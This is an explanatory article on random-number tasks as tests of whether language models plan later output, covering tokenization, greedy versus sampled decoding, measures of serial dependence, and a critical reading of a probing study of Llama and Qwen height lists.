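# Random-number tasks as tests of whether language models plan ahead

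## What planning ahead means for a language model, and why researchers ask for random numbers

Random-number tasks test whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, works out later parts of its text before writing them. A researcher asks the model for a series of random numbers and looks for signs that it had chosen the later ones early. Language models write one small piece of text at a time, and this process doesn't require them to work out the end of a sentence before starting it. Yet they produce rhyming verse and working computer code, which people can hardly do without thinking ahead. How much the models plan ahead is an open question, and a list of numbers is an unusually simple kind of text for testing it.

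In the central study, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Yan, Zhu and Sanborn asked two small open models to guess people's heights and to draw samples from a bell curve. They argue that models learn during training to plan whole sequences, that a human-written prompt disrupts this planning at first, and that the planning recovers as the model's own text accumulates.

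Hidden planning matters because developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better initial training reason better without written steps. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable.

### One token at a time

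A language model generates text one token at a time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes a token as a word or a piece of a word. In a list of numbers, the commas and spaces take up tokens too. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes what happens inside a step. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. It contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the two models that Yan and colleagues used. After the last layer, another table of weights converts the hidden state at the latest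 token into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Layers cannot use later tokens, so a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position.

There are two main ways to pick a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws one at random, after a setting called the temperature, T, has made the probabilities flatter or sharper. If token i has score z(i), its probability becomes

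p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the candidates are 170, 175 and 180, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls toward zero the leading candidate takes everything, which is why researchers write greedy decoding as "temperature 0". *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) treats that setting as fully deterministic: the same prompt always gives the same text.

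Chance therefore enters only at the final selection, where, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a pseudo-random number generator picks a token from the reshaped distribution. The generator is an ordinary algorithm whose output passes for chance, and it is separate from the network. When a model "draws" 175, the generator makes the selection using probabilities the network has computed, so no hidden state from before the draw can contain its result.

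### Why token-by-token writing leaves room for a plan

It is tempting to conclude that a program which only ever computes the next token cannot be planning anything. The chain rule of probability shows why this doesn't follow. For any sequence of tokens a, b, c,

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b),

where the bar means "given". Take a writer who chooses whole pairs of numbers in advance: "3, 7" half the time, "4, 6" with probability 0.3 and "4, 8" with probability 0.2. A second writer works one number at a time. This one opens with 3 or 4 at even odds, always follows 3 with 7, and follows 4 with 6 six times in ten and with 8 otherwise. The second writer produces "4, 6" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, exactly as the first does, and the other pairs match as well. Nobody could tell the two apart from their output, however much of it they collected. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in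 *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the general result: for every distribution over whole sequences there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, take the arithmetic further. They begin with an energy-based model, which scores complete responses, and convert it into a next-token model with the same probabilities. The converted score for writing token y after text s is

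q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y).

Here r is the token's immediate reward, and V combines the scores of all possible continuations. In the example above, the score for starting with 4 must combine the scores of "4, 6" and "4, 8". If a next-token model's scores are right, they therefore reflect possible continuations at every step. Yan and colleagues build on this when they describe next-token training as, in effect, training to plan whole sequences.

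The conversion shows only that suitable next-token scores exist, not that a trained network computes them by working through continuations or that any hidden state holds a particular continuation. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which next-token training fails to produce foresight. Several separate paths lead outward from a central point, and the model must write the path that ends at a named goal. The task is easy when worked backward from the goal, because only one path leads there. During training, however, the model sees the correct path so far and predicts only the next point. After the first step, it can do this by looking up the single link that leads onward, so training gives it little help with the first step, which needs foresight. Both a transformer (the standard network design for language models) and Mamba, a rival design, failed on new graphs of the same kind they had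 trained on. Training to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings.

The same paper addresses a more familiar objection, that small mistakes accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has a roughly 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this describes a model failing to carry out a plan, and that the model may still have learned a good one. Yan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what models learn in training and what they do when they write. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether a given model plans on a given task.

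### Prediction, cause and commitment

Researchers have used the word "planning" for claims ranging from weak to strong, and much of the disagreement about random-number tests comes from switching between them.

The weakest is that someone can predict later output from the hidden state. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe (a simple statistical model trained to predict something from a hidden state) could probably predict many of the later numbers, though counting in twos takes no plan. They also point out that probes can pick up information that the model never uses.

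A stronger claim is that the hidden state causes the later output. Researchers can test this by altering the hidden state and seeing whether the text changes. Similarly, if somebody replaces "fruit" with "bread" on a shopping list and the shopper comes home with bread, that is evidence that the list guided the purchase. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction between encoding evidence, which concerns what information is present, and causal evidence, which concerns what information the model uses.

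Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context in which the word fits. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" makes sense only if the model already represents "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, removing an early representation of Austin might stop the model from writing "Austin", but it would still write "is", so it did not prepare the context for the city's name. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which something in the hidden state must encode the future token and changing it must alter tokens written before that one.

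Commitment is the further claim that a specific choice was already fixed in the model's state before it appeared in the text. A shopping list that says "fruit" leads the shopper to buy fruit but leaves the choice between apples and pears until the shop, so the shopper has not yet committed to either. Similarly, a hidden state could hold something like "a height around 170" and cause the model to write numbers in that region without favoring 172 over 169.

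A model has committed to a later number only if its state already contains that choice. Greedy decoding makes this easy to misjudge, because if the same prompt always gives the same text, every later number is determined once the prompt is complete, whether or not the model has already chosen it. Similarly, the twentieth decimal of 1 divided by 17 is determined before anyone starts the long division, but the person doing it doesn't know that digit until they reach it.

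### What random numbers offer, and the puzzle they raise

Most evidence on planning, including the studies of rhyme, comes from words, and it is hard to measure how close a predicted word is to the one the model writes. Numbers are easier to compare because they lie on a single scale. If a probe predicts 171 and the model writes 172, the prediction can be scored as nearly right, but there is no agreed distance between "accountant" and "biologist". Yan and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the random-number task, which they adapted from research on how people produce random sequences. They can therefore report a result as R², the share of the variation in the later numbers that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score.

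A random-number task can also have a correct answer. If a researcher draws the example numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 30, the numbers a model adds should also average 30, and anyone can measure how far their average is from 30. A story has no correct next sentence to compare against. The height task also lacks such a standard, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, so they added the bell-curve task.

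A third reason to ask for random numbers is that independent draws don't constrain one another. In ordinary prose, each sentence constrains the next, so later text is partly predictable from earlier text whether or not the model has a plan. Yan and colleagues asked their models for independent guesses, reasoning that this would minimize the influence of earlier text on later text.

Asking a model for random numbers does not guarantee them, though. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign when a prompt asks for a random whole number. For the range 1 to 10, models trained to follow instructions favored 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and condition. For 1 to 5, they favored 3 in 30 of 33. In all 15 usable comparisons, a model's choices were less even after instruction training than before. Strong favorites are a separate fault from carry-over, since a loaded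 die can still give independent rolls.

Independence also makes random numbers a puzzling test of planning. Suppose a model did the task perfectly, so that each number it wrote was independent of all the text before it. A hidden state is computed from that text alone, so the number would be independent of the hidden state too. With a fixed prompt, no probe could do better than guess the average every time, and its R² on fresh lists would be about zero at any distance. The look-ahead term V in Blondel and colleagues' formula would have no effect on the choice of number, because in a list of fixed length every number leaves the same continuations open with the same odds, which makes V equal for all of them. There would also be no counterpart to writing "an" before "accountant", because the same comma comes before 158 and 191.

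A perfect random generator could still represent the distribution its later numbers will come from, including the center and spread. That might count as a plan in a loose sense, but it contains no specific later number for a probe to find.

If a probe can predict particular numbers from a fixed prompt, they were not independent random draws. This kind of test can therefore detect a plan for specific numbers only when the model fails to produce the random numbers the prompt asks for. Even then, the model may have selected the numbers early, or it may be following a pattern that a probe could use, such as repeating a short cycle or stepping up and down from the last number. In the height task, Yan and colleagues used greedy decoding, so there were no random draws, and each list was determined entirely by the prompt, including the starting number at its end.

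## Setting up the random-number task

Psychologists have long studied randomness by asking people to produce it, and Yan and colleagues took their height task from this work. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked volunteers to call out random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. Each volunteer imagined repeatedly drawing a slip of paper from a bag, reading the height on it aloud, putting it back and shuffling. A dot on the screen set the pace at 30 heights a minute for five minutes. In one round the bag held every height equally often, and in the other it matched the real population, in which each sex's heights roughly follow a bell curve.

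Nobody told the volunteers the real distribution of heights, but most of them gave more bell-shaped lists in the round that called for that shape. The order of the heights was less random. One person went up by exactly one inch in 91% of the steps, so the researchers dropped that person's lists. The other 20 volunteers' lists had milder regularities.

### Measuring serial dependence

Castillo and colleagues used four measures of serial dependence, the statistical link between a number and those before it:

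- Repetitions are the share of steps in which the next number equals the last one.
- Adjacencies are the share of steps that move by exactly one unit.
- Turning points are the share of steps that reverse the direction of the step before.
- Distance is the average size of a step.

They deleted immediate repeats before working out the last three. Otherwise a list with many repeats would automatically show fewer adjacencies.

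The list 170, 171, 174, 174, 178, 177, 169, 165, 166, 172 has nine steps, one of which is a repeat, so the proportion of repetitions is 1/9, or 0.11. Without the second 174, eight steps remain: +1, +3, +4, −1, −8, −4, +1 and +6. Three of these move by one unit, so the proportion of adjacencies is 3/8, or 0.38. The step sizes add up to 28, so the average distance is 28/8, or 3.5. The direction reverses twice, after 178 and after 165. Seven of the eight steps have an earlier step to compare with, so the proportion of turning points is 2/7, or 0.29.

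These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because someone who only says heights between 170 and 173 will take small steps however random the order is. So Castillo and colleagues shuffled each person's list 10,000 times and averaged each measure over the shuffled versions. Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers, so any consistent gap between the original and shuffled lists must come from the order. For turning points, the baseline is close to two thirds, because three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and all but two (steadily up and steadily down) contain a turn.

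| Measure | Example list | Example list, shuffled | People's lists | People's lists, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Adjacencies | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Turning points | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Average distance | 3.5 | 5.3 | 9.98 | 18.42 |

Ten numbers are too few to show anything, but the volunteers' lists were long. They repeated themselves about a third as often as chance would have it, moved by one unit three times as often, took steps about half the expected size and kept going in the same direction too much. (The distances mix inches and centimeters, because the researchers scored each list in the units the speaker had used.)

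Castillo and colleagues explain the pattern with local sampling, a family of algorithms that statisticians use to draw from complicated distributions. The simplest version starts at the last number, picks a nearby number at random and compares their plausibility. It is more likely to move to the new number if that number is more plausible, and it sometimes stays where it is. Over a long run, its output follows the right distribution, although each number tends to be close to the one before.

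Small steps alone don't explain why people turned so rarely. In the middle of the range there is as much room above as below, so an algorithm that takes small random steps should turn about half the time there, but people turned only 41% of the time. The algorithm that fitted them best therefore also had momentum, so after a step up it tended to step up again. Local sampling was the best account for 14 of the 20 people in one round and 15 in the other, though most of the sampling algorithms repeated numbers too often. In a second experiment, which used syllables that people had learned in a row, a better account was the older theory that people switch between memorized routines, such as counting up.

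If a language model steps from one height to the next in a similar way, its numbers are partly predictable even if it has not planned them. Yan and colleagues do not report repetitions, adjacencies, turning points or distances for their models' lists. Anyone repeating the test should compute all four, which takes a few lines of code, before examining the model's internals.

### How well language models produce random numbers

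Early tests of language models showed that a model can use every digit about equally often while each digit still depends strongly on the one before it. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 lists of random digits from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT. Every digit came up close to 10% of the time. But the model repeated the previous digit in only 0.1% of steps, compared with 10% by chance and 7.6% for people in an earlier study. It moved to a digit one higher or lower in 14% of steps, compared with 18% by chance and 32% for people. Its lists therefore had a different kind of serial dependence from people's.

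Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, studied single numbers instead, making 75,600 separate requests to six models in seven languages, at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. For the range 1 to 10, every model's overall favorite was 7. For 1 to 100, favorites included 37, 42, 47 and 73. Llama 3.1 8B preferred numbers from 42 to 47 and from 81 to 87, and temperature had little effect on its choices. Yan and colleagues later used the same version and size of Llama.

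Two studies from 2026 compared separate requests with single long lists. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, including the bell curve and a weighted coin toss. For each distribution, they asked for 1,000 numbers in one list, then another 1,000 through separate requests for one number each. A set failed if chance alone would produce such a large mismatch with the target distribution less than 1% of the time.

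When models gave their numbers in a list, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed on none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the coin toss. Errors were also larger with separate requests. For a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, GPT-4o's numbers would have had to move by an average of 0.10 to match a true sample with a list, and by 0.27 with separate requests.

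Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of lists to self-correction. A model writing a list can use its earlier numbers to adjust the later ones, for instance by writing some low numbers after several high ones. Independent draws don't compensate for earlier ones, so the correction that improves a list's distribution also makes its numbers depend on one another. The correction had limits, since in the two models tested on longer lists, the match to the distribution got worse beyond about 1,000 numbers.

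Tests of this kind also ignore order. A list that repeatedly counts from 0 to 9 would get a perfect score on a test for evenly spread digits. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for 1,024 random digits in one answer. The digit counts were roughly even, but in some answers the model settled into a fixed cycle of ten digits. One answer repeated 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 almost to its end, so a reader who noticed the cycle could predict nearly everything that followed.

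They also requested many such lists and compared the numbers at the same place in each. Some values appeared more often than others as the first and second digits, even though whole lists could look evenly distributed. When the lists were supposed to follow a bell curve, the first number always fell within a very small range. An average over a whole list can hide a fault in its first number, which is what the Gaussian-sampling test measures.

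Separate requests also gave worse results here. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 requests per distribution to four models, and every set of answers missed its target distribution by more than chance could plausibly explain. With its written reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100. The models seemed to interpret the requests correctly but had difficulty making the random choice. Their written reasoning accurately described the distributions, and when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could convert it into a proper draw from a bell curve.

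Newer models also make uneven choices when told to choose at random. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models this instruction with sets of equally good options, mostly not numbers. They repeated each question 50 times and scored the answers from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (an even spread). On English text questions, average scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5.

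### Choosing what to ask for

Separate requests are the cleaner way to measure which numbers a model produces most often, because no earlier number can influence the answer. A test of planning across numbers needs a list, even though lists introduce serial dependence, because a request for one number leaves no later number to plan. Separate requests are still a useful control, since they show which numbers the model produces most often when it hasn't already written any.

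The prompt can describe the target distribution or show samples from it. Zhao and colleagues gave the name and parameters of each distribution, so the target was exact and the models didn't have to infer it from data. Yan and colleagues showed 64 samples in their Gaussian-sampling test and didn't name the distribution. Showing samples is closer to how a model ordinarily continues a text, but it adds a source of error. With a standard deviation of 10, the average of 64 samples typically misses the true mean by about 10/√64, or 1.25, so even a model that used the samples perfectly would be slightly off. Repeating the test with fresh samples averages this error out.

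Their height prompt takes a third approach, relying on what the model learned in training. They ask for guesses at the heights of "individuals randomly drawn from the UK population" without giving a mean or a spread. People do this fairly well, although the volunteers' lists had a standard deviation of about 12 cm, when the real figure is 6 or 7 cm for each sex. Models may produce too narrow a spread instead. When Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write image descriptions of people whose heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the actual figures ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. A narrow spread makes predictions harder to score, because R² compares the errors with the total variation. A 2 cm error that barely lowers R² when heights vary by 10 cm lowers it greatly when they vary by only 2 cm, so it helps to report the error in centimeters as well.

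The range of numbers also matters. In a random list of digits, each digit matches the one before it a tenth of the time, so a model that never repeats a digit twice in a row rules out one of ten candidates at every step, and a probe can exploit that. When the numbers are heights with dozens of possible values, a probe learns much less from the lack of repeats. Models also favor certain numbers, such as 3 and 7, most strongly when the range is small.

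Yan and colleagues also had to choose starting values, because greedy decoding would otherwise have given them the same list every time. They ended each prompt with a different first height and let the model continue until the list held 60 numbers. They report 69 such lists per model, with starting values from 151 to 220 cm. (That range contains 70 whole numbers, so one must be missing.)

This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it ties every difference between the lists to a single number that the researchers chose. Some of these numbers are also unlikely heights. Castillo and colleagues cite a mean of 176.4 cm and a standard deviation of 7.0 cm for British men, so 220 cm is more than six standard deviations above the mean. A list that starts there may come down over the next few numbers, and the starting height would then predict those numbers even if the model hadn't planned them.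 Researchers could limit this problem by drawing the starting values from the real distribution of heights, or by varying the wording of the prompt instead of the starting value.

### Greedy decoding or sampling

The choice of decoding method sets an upper limit on how well anyone can predict later numbers. Under temperature sampling, a hidden state cannot contain the result of a later draw. Let h be a hidden state early in the list and y a number that comes later. The variation in y splits into two parts:

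Var(y) = Var(E[y | h]) + E[Var(y | h)].

The first part is the variation in the value one would expect for y after seeing h. The second is the variation that remains even when h is known, and it includes the effect of every random draw made after h. No probe can recover the second part, so the highest R² that any probe can reach on fresh lists is

Var(E[y | h]) / Var(y).

Suppose the expected value of y varies across lists with a standard deviation of 6 cm, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 8 cm. The total variance is 36 + 64 = 100, so the best possible R² is 36/100 = 0.36. A score of 0.3 would then be close to the maximum, even though it is far below 1.

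Greedy decoding adds no randomness after h. If h identifies which of the lists the model is writing, the second part of the sum is zero and the highest possible R² is 1 at every distance, even for the last number. Yan and colleagues chose greedy decoding "to maximize the planning behavior", but it would raise the score a probe can reach even for a model with no plan.

Greedy decoding also changes the task. A model that had learned to produce independent heights would assign the same probabilities at every place in the list, whatever it had written before. Greedy decoding would pick the most probable height each time, producing a list like 170, 170, 170. If a greedy list varies, like the "182, 163, 159" that Yan and colleagues give as an example of the format, the probabilities must depend on the earlier text, so the numbers cannot be the independent guesses that the prompt asks for.

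Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities and lets a researcher collect many different lists from one prompt. Neither the prompt nor a starting value can then explain the differences between lists, so any information in the hidden state about later numbers must come through the numbers already written. A researcher can check whether the hidden state improves on predictions made from those earlier numbers alone. Sampling this way lowers the maximum achievable R² and requires more lists.

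Raising the temperature further does not solve the problem of favorite numbers. Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 10, and none produced a set of separate answers that matched the target. Coronado-Blázquez found that at a temperature of 2, GPT-4o-mini added nonsense to 10–15% of its answers.

It makes sense to collect both greedy and sampled lists. Greedy lists allow a direct comparison with Yan and colleagues' results, and sampled lists show how much of the result depends on removing randomness from decoding.

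### How a number becomes tokens

A probe reads the hidden state at a particular token, so the researcher has to know which tokens belong to which number. Programmers usually describe the two model families as differing here. On that description, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) in Llama 3.1 keeps up to three digits together, while the one in Qwen 2.5 gives every digit its own token. The entries in a list would then split as follows, with a vertical bar between tokens:

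| Text in the list | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| comma, space, 182 | comma \| space \| 182 | comma \| space \| 1 \| 8 \| 2 |
| comma, space, -14 | comma \| space and minus sign \| 14 | comma \| space and minus sign \| 1 \| 4 |

Yan and colleagues count three tokens per height for both models: the number, the comma and the space. This fits the Llama column. If Qwen 2.5 does split heights into digits, each height takes five tokens, counting the comma and the space. Moving forward three tokens at a time from a comma would then reach another comma only at every fifth stop, and the other stops would be digits or spaces. The researchers may have lined up the positions in some other way, for example by storing one hidden state per number, but the paper gives a single formula for both models. Anyone who repeats the experiment could settle this by printing the tokens of one list with their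 positions.

Splitting a number into digits can also change which number greedy decoding picks. Suppose a model gives the height 180 a probability of 0.30, 171 a probability of 0.28, 172 a probability of 0.22 and 173 a probability of 0.20. If each height is one token, greedy decoding writes 180. If each digit is a token, the model first writes 1 and then chooses between 7, with a combined probability of 0.70, and 8, with 0.30. It writes 7 and then 1, producing 171, although 180 was the most probable height.

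Digits also make it harder to tell when the model has chosen a number. Once it has written "17", it has narrowed the height down to the 170s, so a probe that reads the state at the 7 can predict the height to within a few centimeters from the digits already written. A fair test of looking ahead should read the state before the model writes the number's first digit.

The Gaussian-sampling test adds negative numbers, so the model must choose the sign before it chooses any digits. Small errors in the probability of a minus sign can therefore shift the average a lot, since changing 14 to -14 lowers the number by 28.

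## Predicting later numbers from the model's hidden state

Researchers who probe hidden states mostly find information about the next few tokens, which makes language models seem to plan only a short way ahead. To explain this, Yan and colleagues proposed that the model plans the whole list but revises the plan as it generates more text. They used the height task to test this theory.

### The Bayesian account

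They start by writing the probability of the next token x, given a prompt I, as a sum over every complete continuation s:

P(x | I) = Σ P(x | s) P(s | I).

If s is a full list of heights, P(x | s) is 1 when the list begins with x and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all lists that begin with x. The formula holds for any program that writes token by token, including one without a plan. The substantive claim is that, before the model writes the first number, its hidden states contain something like P(s | I), a set of weights on possible lists.

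Bayes' rule splits those weights into two parts:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for each list and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. P(s) is the prior, the probability that the model learned in training to assign to the list for this kind of task in general. P(I | s), which Yan and colleagues call the planning likelihood, measures how well the list would explain the prompt.

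Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to lists that stay close to 170 and 0.2 to lists that spread out as real heights do. A prompt for random people favors the spread-out lists by only 3 to 2. The products are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which rescale to 0.73 and 0.27, so lists near 170 are still more likely. If the context later favors the spread-out lists by 36 to 1, the products are 0.8 and 7.2, and the spread-out lists become more likely, with a probability of 0.9.

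Yan and colleagues believe that something similar happens as a model writes. They assume that a human-written prompt leaves the model less certain about the continuation than its own text would:

H[P(s | human-written prompt)] > H[P(s | model's own text)].

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty and is zero when one option is certain. In the example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.47 bits. The prior has more influence while uncertainty is high, but as the model's own numbers fill the context, the likelihood sharpens and outweighs it. As evidence that the two kinds of text differ for a model, the paper cites Harrison's comparison of random digits from people and GPT-3.5, along with work showing that models can often recognize their own writing.

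Bayes' rule alone would not produce this change. If a model draws numbers from its current mix of plans, most of them come from the leading plan and count as evidence for it. Averaged over many draws, the weights in the example would stay at 0.73 and 0.27. Yan and colleagues attribute the systematic move from one plan to the other to the likelihood, which they expect to sharpen because the context has come to resemble the model's own language. They don't derive why it should sharpen in favor of the list that the prompt requested.

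The idea that models can plan whole lists comes from a mathematical result by Blondel and colleagues, in which the score for a next token includes a term for all possible continuations. Calculating that term directly is infeasible because 70 possible heights and 60 places give about 10^110 lists, so a network would have to learn a shortcut. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token model matches the best possible whole-sequence model, but the proof doesn't account for training errors or the limits of a real network. They checked the result on artificial models small enough to sum over every sequence.

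They also suggest that models plan poorly because training has failed to reach the best solution. Yan and colleagues instead blame the mismatch between human-written prompts and the model's own language. If the mismatch is the cause, planning should improve when the model continues its own text, but it should stay poor if training is the cause.

### What the account predicts

A hidden state can reflect the model's plan at that token, but the number eight tokens later comes from the plan at that later token. Early in the list the plan is still changing, so the two plans differ and a probe of the hidden state predicts the later number poorly. Once the plan has settled, a probe should do better at the same distance. Predictions should also get worse as the distance grows, because the plan has more time to change.

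The account also predicts that the prior will bias the first few numbers away from the distribution specified in the prompt, and that later numbers will match it more closely. Yan and colleagues used the Gaussian-sampling test to check this.

Both predictions rest on the assumption about uncertainty, but Yan and colleagues did not measure uncertainty. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides some support, with results close to what they assume. It tracks the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In most of the tasks tested, the branching factor fell as Llama models wrote more. Experiments that substituted different opening text suggested that much of the fall came from the models continuing their own output. Unexpected text pushed the branching factor back up.

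*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. Averaged over 5,000 samples per model, the entropy at each step rose as the models wrote, while in human text it stays roughly constant. The study also found that instruction training lowers entropy. Both of Yan and colleagues' models have had such training, but lower entropy overall doesn't imply that entropy falls as a model writes.

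Anyone repeating the height task could check the assumption by recording the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each number. This takes almost no extra work because the model already computes those probabilities. A second run could replace the model's first 20 heights with 20 that a person called out. If Yan and colleagues are right, the entropy should be higher after the person's heights.

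### Fitting the probe

As each model wrote its 69 greedy lists of heights, Yan and colleagues saved the hidden states at every new token.

Their probe is a linear regression, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

y(t + Δ) = φ(t) · ω(Δ) + b(Δ), with Δ from 0 to 172.

Here φ(t) is the hidden state at token t, and y(t + Δ) is the height Δ tokens later. The weights ω(Δ) and the constant b(Δ) come from fitting the equation to the lists. When Δ = 0, the probe uses the hidden state at a height that is already in the text, so a high score there is not evidence of planning.

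Ordinary regression breaks down when there are thousands of weights and only 69 lists, because endlessly many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. LASSO regression deals with this by charging for weights. In its usual form, it looks for the weights that minimize

(1/2n) Σ (actual height − predicted height)² + α Σ |weight|,

where n is the number of examples and α sets the size of the charge. An entry that contributes too little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the hidden state. Yan and colleagues set α to 0.3.

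The effect of the LASSO penalty depends on how much the heights vary. Suppose a single hidden-state entry is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. If their correlation is 0.5, ordinary regression gives the entry a weight of 5 and LASSO gives it 4.7. If the correlation is only 0.02, the ordinary weight is 0.2, which is smaller than the penalty of 0.3, so LASSO drops the entry. When LASSO keeps an entry with correlation r and the heights have standard deviation σ, the penalty lowers R² from r² to r² − (α/σ)². R² falls by 0.0009 when σ is 10 cm but by 0.09 when it is 1 cm, so the same α has a much larger effect at places where all the lists have similar heights. The scale of the hidden states also matters, because an entry with small values needs a large weight to have any effect. Yan and colleagues do not mention rescaling the hidden states,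 so anyone repeating the test should report whether they did.

They used the probe in two ways. To see how far ahead the states were informative, they fitted one regression per offset and pooled examples from all along the lists. To see whether prediction improved as the lists grew, they fixed the offset at eight tokens and fitted a separate regression at each comma:

y(q + 8) = φ(q) · ω(q) + b(q), with q = 3i + 1 and i from 0 to 57.

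The pooled regression at eight tokens has about 4,000 examples, whereas each regression at a single comma has 69, one per list. A regression with thousands of weights can fit 69 examples much more easily than 4,000, so the R² values from the two analyses are not comparable. The single-comma regressions all have the same number of examples, so comparing early and late commas is fairer.

### Which number is eight tokens ahead

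Each height takes up three tokens (a space, the height itself, and a comma), so the eighth token after a comma is the third height ahead.

That spacing is right for Llama but not for Qwen, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama versions have a token for every number of up to three digits. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, checked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself and found that it uses one token for a one-digit number and two for a two-digit number, with another increase at 100. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Qwen 2.5 also keeps the space before a number as a separate token. A height in Qwen's lists therefore takes five tokens, not three.

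| Tokens after a comma | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | first height ahead | first digit of the first height ahead |
| 5 | second height ahead | next comma |
| 8 | third height ahead | middle digit of the second height ahead |
| 12 | a comma | first digit of the third height ahead |

If Yan and colleagues counted Qwen's actual tokens, an offset of eight from a comma reached only the second height ahead, and the largest offset, 172, reached about the 35th instead of the 58th. If they aligned positions by height, the target at offset eight was the third height ahead in both models. The counting method affects any comparison between the models because nearer numbers are easier to predict. To match Llama's distance in Qwen, a researcher would read the hidden state at an actual comma and predict the whole height that begins 12 tokens later.

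### Short-sighted at first, then steadier

Hidden states predicted later heights to some extent in almost every layer of both models. At the commas, this information was present from the early layers on. At the heights, the early and middle layers mainly reflected the height just written, and information about later heights appeared in the later layers.

R² fell steeply as the offset grew. But with the offset fixed at eight tokens, it rose as the list went on, reaching nearly 0.8 in Llama and approaching 1.0 in Qwen. Yan and colleagues show this rise for layers 15 to 25 of Llama and 10 to 20 of Qwen. If heights at a given position in the lists have a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.8 means the probe's typical error is about 4.5 cm, compared with 10 cm for guessing the average every time.

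Yan and colleagues think the two results together confirm their account. If the model could only ever plan a short way ahead, its score would also fall steeply with distance, but the score at eight tokens should be as low at the end of the list as at the start. They take the rise to suggest that the model could plan further all along. They think early hidden states fail to predict later numbers because the model goes on to change its plan, and that once the plan settles, the model follows it closely.

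They write that earlier findings of short-sighted planning might have come from weaknesses in how researchers designed or measured the tests, but they argue from their own experiments that the effect is real and has a systematic cause. They suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why models often improve their answers by reworking their own drafts. A major limitation they name is that ordinary prose may not show the same pattern.

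The rise fits their account, but a list that gradually settles into a repeating pattern would also become easier to predict. The experiment also doesn't show that it matters whether the model wrote the heights itself, because no list contained a long run of heights from another source.

### How other researchers have probed for later output

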